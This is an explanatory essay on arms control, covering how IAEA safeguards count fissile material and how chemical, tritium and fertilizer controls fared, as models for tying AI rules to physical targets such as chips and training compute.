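# Nuclear safeguards, chemical schedules and the search for a stable physical target in AI rules

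## Background: the treaties, the materials and the computing terms

Some arms control treaties work by keeping track of a material. The leading example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states are not turning civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons. The definition of what the inspectors count has barely changed since then, although the technology around the two metals has changed a great deal. In 1970 most enriched uranium came from gaseous diffusion plants, huge installations that pumped uranium gas through porous barriers. Now nearly all of it comes from centrifuges, which have gone through several generations. Reactors and warheads have changed too.

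That definition is in Article XX of the IAEA's 1956 Statute. The article defines "special fissionable material" as plutonium-239, uranium-233, uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233, and anything containing them. A second category, "source material", covers natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. Neither category includes machines. The agency's Board of Governors can add materials, and in 1999 it considered neptunium and americium, two reactor by-products that might also be used in an explosive. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the Board judged the risk from neptunium considerably lower than that from uranium or plutonium, and saw practically none from americium. It set up a monitoring scheme based on voluntary exchanges of letters with states and left the definition unchanged.

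A common objection to international rules for artificial intelligence (AI), here called the pacing objection, is that the technology changes faster than governments can make rules for it. Governments need years to negotiate a description of what a rule restricts and more years to ratify it, so the rule is out of date before it takes effect. According to the chronology in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*, Ireland put a first draft resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons to the United Nations in 1958, serious negotiations began in 1965, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. An AI company can replace its leading model many times in twelve years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that critics of proposals for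 an "IAEA for AI" commonly cite the speed of AI development.

A rule for a fast-moving technology can fix on a control target (the thing a rule counts, limits or inspects) that changes more slowly than the technology around it. A state that swaps diffusion for centrifuges, or centrifuges for lasers, still produces enriched uranium, which the 1956 definition still covers. Hatz recounts that several scholars in the AI debate likewise propose governing physical inputs, above all advanced chips, rather than software. This approach works only if every route to the harm needs the target, in amounts that change slowly, and if outsiders can measure it, withhold it and tell its forbidden uses from its permitted ones. A given technology may have no such target.

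### The three weapons treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties, according to an IAEA brochure on safeguards. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone else and to negotiate toward disarmament. The others give up nuclear weapons, keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and accept safeguards, the measures by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

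The IAEA was founded in 1957, before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to promote nuclear energy and police its use. It is not a party to the treaty, but it now has a legal duty to apply safeguards for 190 states. Its inspectors, who number about 275, cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

The treaty is under heavy strain, mostly from disputes that are not about technology, and a durable definition of the material does not keep a state from leaving. In May 2026 the conference that reviews the treaty every few years ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference president put much of the blame on a single sentence saying that Iran can never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and also objected that the final draft had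 dropped a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. By November, members of Iran's parliament were discussing whether to leave the treaty, as Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It is stricter than the NPT in one respect, because it does not allow any group of countries to keep the weapons it covers. It bans the development, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires countries to destroy all they have, according to a summary by NTI, an American non-profit organization. The Arms Control Association lists 193 parties. Israel has signed but not ratified the convention, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical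 Weapons (OPCW) implements the convention, and its inspectors visit chemical plants as well as weapons sites.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the oldest of the outright bans. It opened for signature in 1972, entered into force in 1975 and has more than 180 parties. They agree never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention has no counterpart to the IAEA or the OPCW and no routine inspections.

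### Fissile material and how states make it

All atoms of an element have the same number of protons, but they can have different numbers of neutrons. These variants are called isotopes. Uranium-235 has 143 neutrons and uranium-238 has 146. The two are almost identical chemically, but they react differently when a neutron hits them.

A neutron that strikes a uranium-235 nucleus can split it, which releases energy and two or three new neutrons. If, on average, more than one of these splits another nucleus, the number of fissions grows geometrically. If the number doubles at each step, the eightieth doubling brings $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$, fissions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, the eighty steps take less than a millionth of a second.

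Neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split a fissile isotope. The IAEA gives uranium-233, uranium-235, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 as examples. Only sufficiently fast neutrons can split uranium-238, and neutrons lose energy as they collide with nuclei, so pure uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction in any amount. In policy, "fissile material" means material that can sustain a chain reaction, chiefly plutonium and uranium enriched in uranium-235.

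Fissile material is scarce in nature. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, and plutonium occurs only in traces. A state that wants a nuclear weapon therefore has to make its material, and there are two main ways to do that.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically almost identical, so the usual methods exploit their small difference in mass. In a centrifuge plant, machines spin a gaseous uranium compound, uranium hexafluoride, very fast. Molecules containing uranium-238 are heavier by less than 1% and drift slightly toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. A single centrifuge enriches the gas only a little, so operators connect many in a cascade, with each stage feeding the next.

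The quantities follow from conservation of mass. Let $x_f$ be the share of uranium-235 in the feed, $x_p$ the share in the product and $x_w$ the share left in the waste. Then the feed needed for each kilogram of product is

$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{x_p - x_w}{x_f - x_w}$$

If natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235 and the waste contains 0.3%, making a kilogram of reactor fuel enriched to 4% takes about 9 kilograms of natural uranium. Making a kilogram enriched to 90%, a typical level for weapons, takes about 224. The IAEA sets the boundary between low enriched and high enriched uranium at 20%.

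The other way is to make plutonium in a reactor. Most of the uranium in ordinary reactor fuel is uranium-238, and some of its nuclei capture a neutron without splitting. This produces uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239. Every reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes plutonium, whether or not its operator intends to, and a large power reactor makes on the order of 200 kilograms a year. Thorium behaves similarly and yields uranium-233.

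Plutonium in spent fuel is not yet much use to a weapon builder because it is mixed with leftover uranium and fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms. Separating out the plutonium is called reprocessing. Chemical separation works here because plutonium and uranium are different elements. The plant dissolves the fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium with solvents. Radiation makes the job difficult, forcing operators to work by remote control behind thick shielding. Some countries also reprocess fuel for civilian purposes, mixing the recovered plutonium with uranium to use again as fuel.

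Making the enriched uranium or plutonium is generally the hard part of building a first nuclear weapon, and a state that has the material has done most of the work. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, spent more than 80% of its money on the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the material, and only about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Its scientists were so confident in the simpler of their two designs, which fired one piece of enriched uranium into another, that the United States used it on Hiroshima without a full test. The plutonium bomb was harder to design because it needed a precisely timed implosion, and the Americans did test that one beforehand.

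The IAEA classifies materials similarly. "Direct use material" can go into an explosive without further enrichment or time in a reactor. It includes high enriched uranium, uranium-233 and nearly all plutonium, even the plutonium in spent fuel. Natural and low enriched uranium are "indirect use material" because they need further processing to produce direct use material. Inspectors use a working figure of only 8 kilograms for the amount of plutonium at which the possibility of making an explosive cannot be ruled out.

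### Chips, training and weights

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's input. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random values, has the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training shape the model further, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, without changing the weights.

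Both activities run on chips, small pieces of silicon that carry billions of transistors. Specialized AI chips do many multiplications and additions at the same time. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do about $10^{15}$ of these operations a second in the number format common in training. Developers link thousands of such chips in a data center, a building or campus that supplies electricity, cooling and fast connections between the chips.

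Compute is the amount of computing work that goes into training or running a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Compute is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is the rate at which the chip does this work. A slower chip can deliver the same compute if it runs for longer.

For the most common type of model a rule of thumb gives the training compute $C$ from the number of weights $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

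$$C \approx 6ND$$

The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. The model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition to process the token, and calculating how to adjust the weights afterward takes about four more operations. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens thus takes about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. If 10,000 H100s each sustain 40% of their top speed, a reasonable figure in practice, the training takes about 17 days.

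Inference doesn't adjust the weights, so it takes about two operations per weight for each token, or $2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token for the same model. Once the model has processed 30 trillion tokens for its users, three times as many as it was trained on, inference has used as much compute as training did.

Training produces a file containing the model's weights. At two bytes per weight, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone can copy the file like any other, and whoever has a copy can run the model without repeating the training. Running it for a single user takes only a handful of chips, while the training run took thousands.

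## What makes a physical target stable enough to anchor a rule

Rules against nuclear weapons can involve counting plutonium (a material), restricting the sale of centrifuges (equipment), forbidding reprocessing (an activity) or banning nuclear explosions (an effect). States have used all four kinds of control target, and some go out of date sooner than others.

Rules that target equipment usually become outdated fastest. A rule written for gaseous diffusion plants would have missed centrifuges. A rule that targets an activity lasts longer if it describes the activity by its result, since "separating plutonium from spent fuel" covers any solvent and any machine. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), an American plan for international control of atomic energy, chose this kind of target. It proposed ending every nation's legal right to "intrinsically dangerous" activities, meaning those that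 were or could become steps in making a bomb, and giving them to an international organization.

A rule that targets an effect depends least on a device's design. A ban on nuclear explosions, for example, covers any device that produces one. But outsiders can observe an explosion only once it has happened, when the state already has its bomb, and they may not be sure what they have observed. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban and the United States wanted seven, because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

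Counting plutonium is attractive because the material exists before anyone builds a weapon from it, and it stays the same when the machines that make it change.

### The argument and its five premises

The case for tying a rule to a physical target runs as follows:

1. Every practical route to the harm needs the target (necessity).
2. The amount needed for the harm changes slowly (constancy).
3. Outsiders can find the target and measure how much there is (measurability).
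4. Someone can withhold access to it (excludability).
5. Forbidden use differs from permitted use in form, amount or place (separability).

If all five premises hold, the rule keeps working when designs change, because a new design still needs roughly the same amount of the same thing. The reply to the pacing objection rests on necessity and constancy. The rule needs the other three to work at all, whether it is new or decades old.

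If a target meets every other condition but is not necessary for doing harm, anyone who wants to do harm takes another route, and the rule mostly burdens people who use the target for ordinary purposes. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* put necessity first. It called uranium "indispensable" and said that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. It argued that only very light and very heavy nuclei release energy on a large scale, and that among the heavy ones uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium cannot do so without uranium, but someone who had diverted a fair amount of uranium could use it to turn thorium into explosive material. The report therefore called for controlling thorium too, as a margin for error.

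The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report wrongly predicted that people would not be able to sustain fusion reactions on earth for the foreseeable future. The United States exploded a large fusion device less than seven years later, in November 1952. But a hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off the fusion, so uranium remained indispensable and a rule that targeted it still covered the new weapon.

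If only constancy fails, the rule names the right thing but its number goes out of date. Let the amount needed today be $A_0$ and let it halve every $h$ years. After $t$ years the amount needed is

$$A(t) = A_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

If the amount needed halves every year, a threshold that was right at the start is 32 times too high after five years. Regulators can keep lowering it, but each cut subjects more ordinary users to the rule. Daley expects something like this for AI, and accepts training compute as a near-term target but not as a permanent one.

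If states can't measure a target, they have to take each other's word about it. Daley's account of the test-ban debate shows that how much measurement is enough is partly a political question. A state can muffle an underground test by exploding the device in a large cavity, but estimates of how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out and what would happen to a state that was caught.

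If a target lacks only excludability, inspectors can watch a danger grow but cannot cut off the supply. Uranium largely met this condition in 1946. The mineral is widespread, but the committee's advisers believed that high concentrations occur only under special geological conditions, so an authority would have to control only limited areas.

Without separability, a government has to choose between banning useful activity and tolerating the dangerous kind. To avoid this choice, the American planners considered "denaturing" nuclear explosives, or altering the material so that it does not readily work in a bomb. Denatured material might then be safe enough to license for national or private use. But *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* did not claim that a system based on denaturing alone would be adequate.

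### Four things that can be stable

A regime can have a stable target while other parts of it change, so it helps to consider the target, the numerical threshold, the measuring method and the procedure for changing the list separately.

Test bans have had the same target, nuclear explosions, since 1963, but the means of detecting them have changed a great deal. According to Daley, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing concepts that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A threshold can also change when the material it covers does not. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, was no less useful in warheads after 2011 than before. Yet in that year the U.S. Department of Energy raised the minimum quantity of tritium that its facilities must report from 0.01 grams to 1 gram, according to *Assessment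 of Challenges for Tritium Accountancy and Control in Fusion Energy Systems* (Sindelar, Babineau and colleagues, 2023).

A procedure for revising the target matters most when the target turns out to be incomplete. The IAEA's Board of Governors followed such a procedure when it reviewed neptunium. The planners of 1946 wanted this flexibility. They aimed for arrangements with "a reasonable prospect of validity for the next decade or two", and thought that adding a material later would be far easier than setting up the system. So thresholds and methods can change often without making a regime fail, provided that some body has the authority to change them without a new treaty.

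### Distinguishable and niche technologies

Political scientists have proposed shorter lists of the traits that make a technology controllable. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) uses two. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which is close to separability. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It doesn't exactly match any of the five conditions, but it bears on measurability. Inspectors who examine a widespread technology also learn about much else, so a state might refuse to let outsiders measure something even when it could.

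Vaynman and Volpe applied the two traits to 24 weapons technologies, splitting some by period to get 29 episodes. They expected the worst results where a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used, a combination they call the "dead zone". Five episodes fell there, including cyber weapons and recent drones, and the only treaty among them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. They rated 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate and five as neutral. They coded the traits and judged the outcomes themselves, so the tally is weaker evidence than it looks and less persuasive than the case histories.

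In two of those histories, how easily weapons could be separated from civilian technology changed within about a decade. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The United States wanted to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on well-known pads above ground. American negotiators dropped the demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Military and civilian satellites, however, became harder to tell apart. Observers could distinguish the early ones, but by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, which also failed, Soviet negotiators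 repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone. However, their data set excludes anything that can be a component of a weapon but not a weapon itself, and they give a microprocessor as an example. Their forecast is therefore about AI systems, and their evidence doesn't directly test a rule on chips.

*Governability-By-Design* (C.K., 2025) suggests that the physics of uranium was a happy accident, because a weapon needs much higher enrichment than an ordinary power reactor does. If most natural uranium were uranium-235, a state could build a bomb from mined uranium without an enrichment plant, and inspectors could not use enrichment levels to distinguish weapons material from reactor fuel.

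Yet Vaynman and Volpe class nuclear technology as hard to distinguish between civilian and military uses. The same plant can enrich uranium for fuel or for weapons, and an American intelligence estimate of 1963 described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". In their account, inspections became acceptable because nuclear technology is niche. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear industry, but they mentioned no security risk outside that industry.

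Both accounts can be right, since C.K. describes a sample of uranium and Vaynman and Volpe describe the plant that produced it. But the happy accident does not apply to plutonium, which needs no enrichment. If luck made nuclear weapons governable, much of that luck was that few materials work in a weapon and people use them for little else.

### Tritium: necessary for which harm?

Whether a material is necessary depends on the harm a rule is meant to prevent, as tritium illustrates. Weapon designers put a few grams of it, mixed with deuterium (also a form of hydrogen), into the core of a fission bomb. The two fuse and release neutrons that split more of the plutonium or uranium. This "boosting" allows smaller and more powerful warheads. The IAEA nevertheless does not safeguard tritium, because it is not fissile. Sindelar and colleagues point out that nobody can make a nuclear device from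 tritium without fissile material.

A state can also build a first bomb without any tritium, so the omission makes sense if the aim is to stop new nuclear powers, but less sense if the aim is to limit advanced arsenals. Kalinowski and Colschen (1995), in *International control of tritium to prevent horizontal proliferation*, proposed an international system covering every civilian facility that produces or handles tritium, and a halt to fresh supplies for weapons. Tritium suits such a halt unusually well because half of any stock decays in about 12 years, compared with about 24,000 years for plutonium-239. They concluded that removing all tritium would greatly reduce the explosive yield of the American arsenal. Rahman (2026), in *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification*, still calls for states to include tritium in their transparency arrangements.

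Fusion power could make accurate tritium measurement more important. Laboratories licensed to store tritium hold about 10 to 100 grams each, according to *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026), while a fusion plant supplying one gigawatt of electricity would need about 160 kilograms a year. Sindelar and colleagues put the practical error of the usual method for measuring tritium gas in tanks at 1% to 5%, and the error for flowing gas at a few percent. Even a 1% error on 160 kilograms is 1.6 kilograms, enough to boost several hundred warheads.

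That arithmetic probably makes diversion look too easy. An expert panel whose findings Sindelar and colleagues report noted that a plant has to breed more tritium than it burns, and that a thief could take only the excess without starving the plant of fuel. Extracting gas unnoticed from a closed, flowing system is also very hard. Still, the panel thought it would be very challenging to prove that nobody had diverted any tritium. The IAEA has no significant quantity for tritium, and Sindelar and colleagues doubt that the concept applies to it.

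Another option is to control the lithium-6 that fusion plants would use to breed tritium. *Lithium enrichment threatens to curb fusion deployment* (2026) raises the possibility of separate "fusion grade" and "weapons grade" categories. Researchers would look for an enrichment level high enough to breed sufficient tritium but demonstrably far from what a weapon needs. If such a level exists, it could be used to separate civilian from weapons material before the industry grows.

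### Ammonium nitrate: easy to find, hard to control

Ammonium nitrate is a fertilizer and an ingredient in homemade explosives. During the war in Afghanistan, the American general in charge of countering improvised bombs said that up to 80% of them contained ammonium nitrate from fertilizer plants in Pakistan. According to DefenceTalk, he said that each factory produced up to 400,000 metric tons a year and that about 1% of the output reached insurgents.

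If 1% of 400,000 tons of ammonium nitrate went missing, the 4,000 tons lost would be enough for 160,000 bombs at 25 kilograms each. Losing 1% of the plutonium that a large power reactor makes in a year would mean losing about 2 kilograms, a quarter of the IAEA's working figure for one explosive. Chemists can easily identify ammonium nitrate, but the amount needed for harm is too small to stand out in ordinary trade.

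Afghanistan banned calcium ammonium nitrate, a common form of ammonium nitrate fertilizer, in 2009, and Pakistan restricted several forms near the border, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani fertilizer grows both Taliban bombs and Afghan crops* (2013). This hurt farmers because the same fertilizer was used for both bombs and crops. One Afghan grower told Safi (2011), in *Fertiliser Ban Hits Afghan Farmers*, that he used to sell 420 kilograms of dried prunes a year and had picked only 70 kilograms of plums in the year after the ban.

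Fertilizer also proved unnecessary for making bombs. Bomb-makers turned to potassium chlorate, an ingredient of matches and fireworks, and it overtook fertilizer as their preferred explosive, according to a press report that the blog Isegoria reposted. The restrictions may still have done some good. StrategyPage's *Why Potassium Chlorate Matters* (2013) attributes part of the decline in NATO deaths from such bombs after 2009 to the difficulty of getting raw materials. But bomb-makers have many possible ingredients to choose from. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that a committee of the U.S. National Academies put ten chemicals in its highest-priority group alone.

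American officials planned to control the sale of ammonium nitrate instead of banning it. *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program (ANSP)*, a page from the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes a scheme in which buyers or their agents would need a registration number and photo identification, and businesses would keep records of every transaction for two years. The rule would target purchases, so inspectors would check sales records instead of accounting for all the fertilizer in the country.

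## How nuclear safeguards count fissile material

IAEA inspectors try to account for nearly all the civilian uranium and plutonium in a country. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 expressed doubt that inspection alone could work. It argued that if governments kept their own enrichment plants and merely admitted inspectors, each government would stay close to a bomb, and the inspectors would have to guess at its intentions. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Any national enrichment plant would then break the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

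Governments never created this authority. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946 that added penalties no veto could block, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency, which became the IAEA. Its Statute left mines and plants under national control. Under Article III, which the IAEA quotes in its safeguards glossary, the agency could safeguard whatever passed through it, and other activities only if governments asked. For example, inspectors might monitor a single reactor and the fuel that went through it.

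The choice of materials carried over from 1946. Article XX of the IAEA Statute, which defines them, treats uranium as enriched if its proportion of uranium-235 or uranium-233 is higher than in nature. The definition sets no quantity or "weapons-grade" percentage that could go out of date. Governments have amended the Statute three times, in 1963, 1973 and 1989. Each time they changed the rules for the Board of Governors and did not change Article XX.

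The Non-Proliferation Treaty extended safeguards from particular items to all the nuclear material a state has. Each party without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

### What the model agreement covers

Paragraphs 1 and 2 of the model agreement commit a state to accept safeguards on all source and special fissionable material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, at home or anywhere else under its control. Their only purpose is to verify that none of this material goes into nuclear explosives. The agreement gives inspectors no general right to look for bomb designs or watch experiments with conventional explosives.

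Paragraph 28 defines the objective of safeguards as the timely detection of diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material to explosives "or for purposes unknown". Because of those last words, inspectors who find that material is missing do not have to show where it went.

The counting starts later than the planners of 1946 intended, because paragraph 33 exempts mining and ore processing. Under paragraph 34, a state reports certain imports and exports of uranium and thorium at this early stage, but full safeguards begin only when the material is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. The IAEA estimates that a bomb would take about 10 metric tons of natural uranium, so starting later avoids a great deal of work on material that is far from usable in a weapon. But a state with its own mines can hold a stock of uranium concentrate that never enters the full accounts.

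Safeguards on nuclear material end once the IAEA determines that the material has been used up, or that nobody could practicably recover it or use it for any relevant nuclear purpose. A state that wants to use uranium in alloys or ceramics has to agree with the agency on when safeguards can end.

Paragraph 14 contains a larger exemption. The treaty forbids nuclear explosives, but it does not forbid all military uses of nuclear energy, such as submarine reactors. A state may withdraw material from safeguards for such a use if it promises not to make weapons from the material while it is outside safeguards. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, and safeguards resume once the material returns to peaceful use. But the agency has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified details about it.

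This makes paragraph 14 a weak point in separating weapons material from other material. The uranium in a naval reactor can be just as suitable for a bomb as uranium in a weapons store. The difference is where the uranium is, which inspectors may not be able to see, and the state's promise about how it will be used. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and Australia plans to acquire submarines of this kind. Brazil is also developing a nuclear submarine. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the IAEA is still consulting with states that plan naval reactors about the arrangements for them. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) includes safeguards for naval and maritime propulsion among 17 capabilities for which the agency most needs outside support.

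The five recognized nuclear powers have voluntary agreements under which the IAEA inspects selected civilian facilities. The agency does not count their weapons material.

Several other provisions limit what inspectors learn about a country's industry, a concern of West German officials in 1967. The agency may request only the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the drawings on the state's premises and leave them there. As far as technology permits, they measure material at certain "strategic points" instead of moving freely through the plant. A state can also object to an individual inspector, although repeated refusals can go to the Board.

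### From declaration to conclusion

Safeguards accounting begins with the state's own records. A state with a new safeguards agreement sends the IAEA an initial report of all its nuclear material and describes the design of each facility that holds any. It must also run a national accounting system, and IAEA inspectors verify its reports. These systems can be large. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026) counted 2,177 holders of controlled nuclear items in 2025, who filed 4,958 accounting reports. The authority's own staff spent 144 person-days inspecting 127 facilities and other sites.

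The state then divides its facilities into material balance areas, spaces for which someone can measure all the material that enters, leaves and remains inside. An area might be a whole reactor site or one section of a larger plant. In a reprocessing plant, one area might hold the spent fuel as it arrives and another the process that separates the plutonium. The boundary would run through a tank where the operator measures the dissolved fuel, because plutonium is much easier to measure in a well-mixed liquid than in a solid fuel rod. The divisions also help narrow down where any missing material was lost.

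Inspectors measure material differently depending on whether it comes in pieces. Reactor fuel comes in bundles of rods called assemblies, each with a serial number. Inspectors can count the assemblies, read the serial numbers and use radiation detectors to check that the assemblies are not dummies. They can't tell from a serial number whether someone has removed a few rods from a bundle. A better instrument for finding such gaps in spent fuel is another of the IAEA's 17 priorities.

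Powders, gases and liquids have no serial numbers, so they have to be measured. To find out how much plutonium is in a tank, the operator measures the volume of liquid and sends a sample to a laboratory, which measures the concentration. If the tank holds 5,000 liters at 3 grams of plutonium per liter, it contains 15 kilograms of plutonium. Errors in the volume, the sample and the analysis all affect the result.

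Inspectors don't have to remeasure everything. Suppose that a store contains $N$ sealed cans and that a state has secretly emptied $d$ of them. If inspectors open $n$ cans at random, the chance that they find at least one empty can is approximately

$$P \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^d$$

Suppose a state has 200 cans, each holding a kilogram of plutonium, and wants to divert 8 kilograms. If it empties eight cans, inspectors who open 60 at random have roughly a 94% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones. The state could instead take 40 grams from every can, and then opening more cans helps little unless the inspectors can also weigh and analyze the contents accurately.

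About once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory by measuring all the material present. A processing plant usually has to stop and clean out much of its equipment for this. Inspectors then check the results against the books and their own measurements.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on containment and surveillance. An inspector who has measured a container can put a seal on it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, inspectors do not need to measure the contents again. Cameras watch places such as spent fuel ponds, where moving an assembly takes a crane and a heavily shielded cask. The IAEA had nearly 1,400 cameras in place in 2025 and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors say they have "continuity of knowledge" when measurements, seals and images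 together leave no gap in the material's history.

The IAEA draws a conclusion for each state every year. Paragraph 30 requires the agency to state the amount of material unaccounted for in each balance area, with the limits of accuracy. Under paragraph 19, the Board of Governors can report a state to the United Nations Security Council if it finds that the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, even without proof that diversion occurred.

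### How much material, and how soon

Paragraph 28 gives no figures for a "significant" quantity or a "timely" detection. The IAEA sets these values itself, outside the text of the agreements. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
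| High enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20%, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

The amounts are larger than the smallest masses that can explode because they allow for losses during processing, and some critics consider them too high. For uranium, the figures count only the uranium-235. About 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, while almost 1.9 metric tons of reactor fuel enriched to 4% contains 75 kilograms. A large power reactor makes about 25 significant quantities of plutonium a year, all of it in spent fuel.

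For timing, the IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each form of material into metal parts for a weapon. This conversion time assumes that the state has already built and tested the equipment it needs. The agency then sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect the loss of one significant quantity:

| Form of the material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium as metal | days (7 to 10) | one month |
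| The same as pure oxide or in fresh mixed fuel | weeks (1 to 3) | one month |
| The same in spent fuel | months (1 to 3) | three months |
| Low enriched or natural uranium | months (3 to 12) | one year |

In the traditional scheme, inspectors visit a store of separated plutonium every month, a spent fuel pond every three months and a store of low enriched fuel once a year, because some materials are closer to being usable in a bomb than others. Material already in metal form, however, can be made into weapon components in less than a month. A state could finish the components before the next visit, so safeguards at such a store have to deter theft through the near certainty that inspectors will discover it.

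The IAEA now also considers the routes by which a state could obtain weapons material. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how analysts list these routes for a particular state and estimate how long each would take. They class a route as near-term if it takes two years or less, medium-term if it takes between two and five, and long-term if it takes more than five. The agency checks shorter routes and more sensitive materials more often and more intensively. By mid-2025 it had used this method to write or update plans for 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell.

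### The balance and its error

At the end of each period, the accounts for a balance area come down to one equation:

$$\text{MUF} = S_0 + A - R - S_1$$

MUF is the material unaccounted for, $S_0$ the opening stock, $A$ the additions, $R$ the removals and $S_1$ the closing stock. The first three terms on the right give the stock that the books predict, and $S_1$ is the stock that the operator actually finds. If an area starts with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 700, ships 690 and has 305 at the end, the material unaccounted for is

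$$300 + 700 - 690 - 305 = 5 \text{ kilograms}$$

This figure should be zero at a reactor, where the material consists of whole assemblies, but it almost never is at a plant that handles powders or liquids. Some material sticks to pipes and filters, some leaves with the waste, and every measurement has an error. The figure can also be negative, if the operator finds more material than the books list.

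Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant had a large plutonium shortfall without any sign of theft. In 2003, Japanese officials disclosed that over 25 years the plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected from its records, or about 26 significant quantities. They attributed the shortfall largely to plutonium lost in waste and to overestimates of how much the spent fuel had contained. After further study, they reduced the shortfall to 59 kilograms.

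The difficulty grows with the size of the plant. Japan's newer plant, at Rokkasho, would separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year at its full design capacity. The IAEA expects a plant of this type to close its balance with an error of about 1% of throughput, which at Rokkasho would be about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

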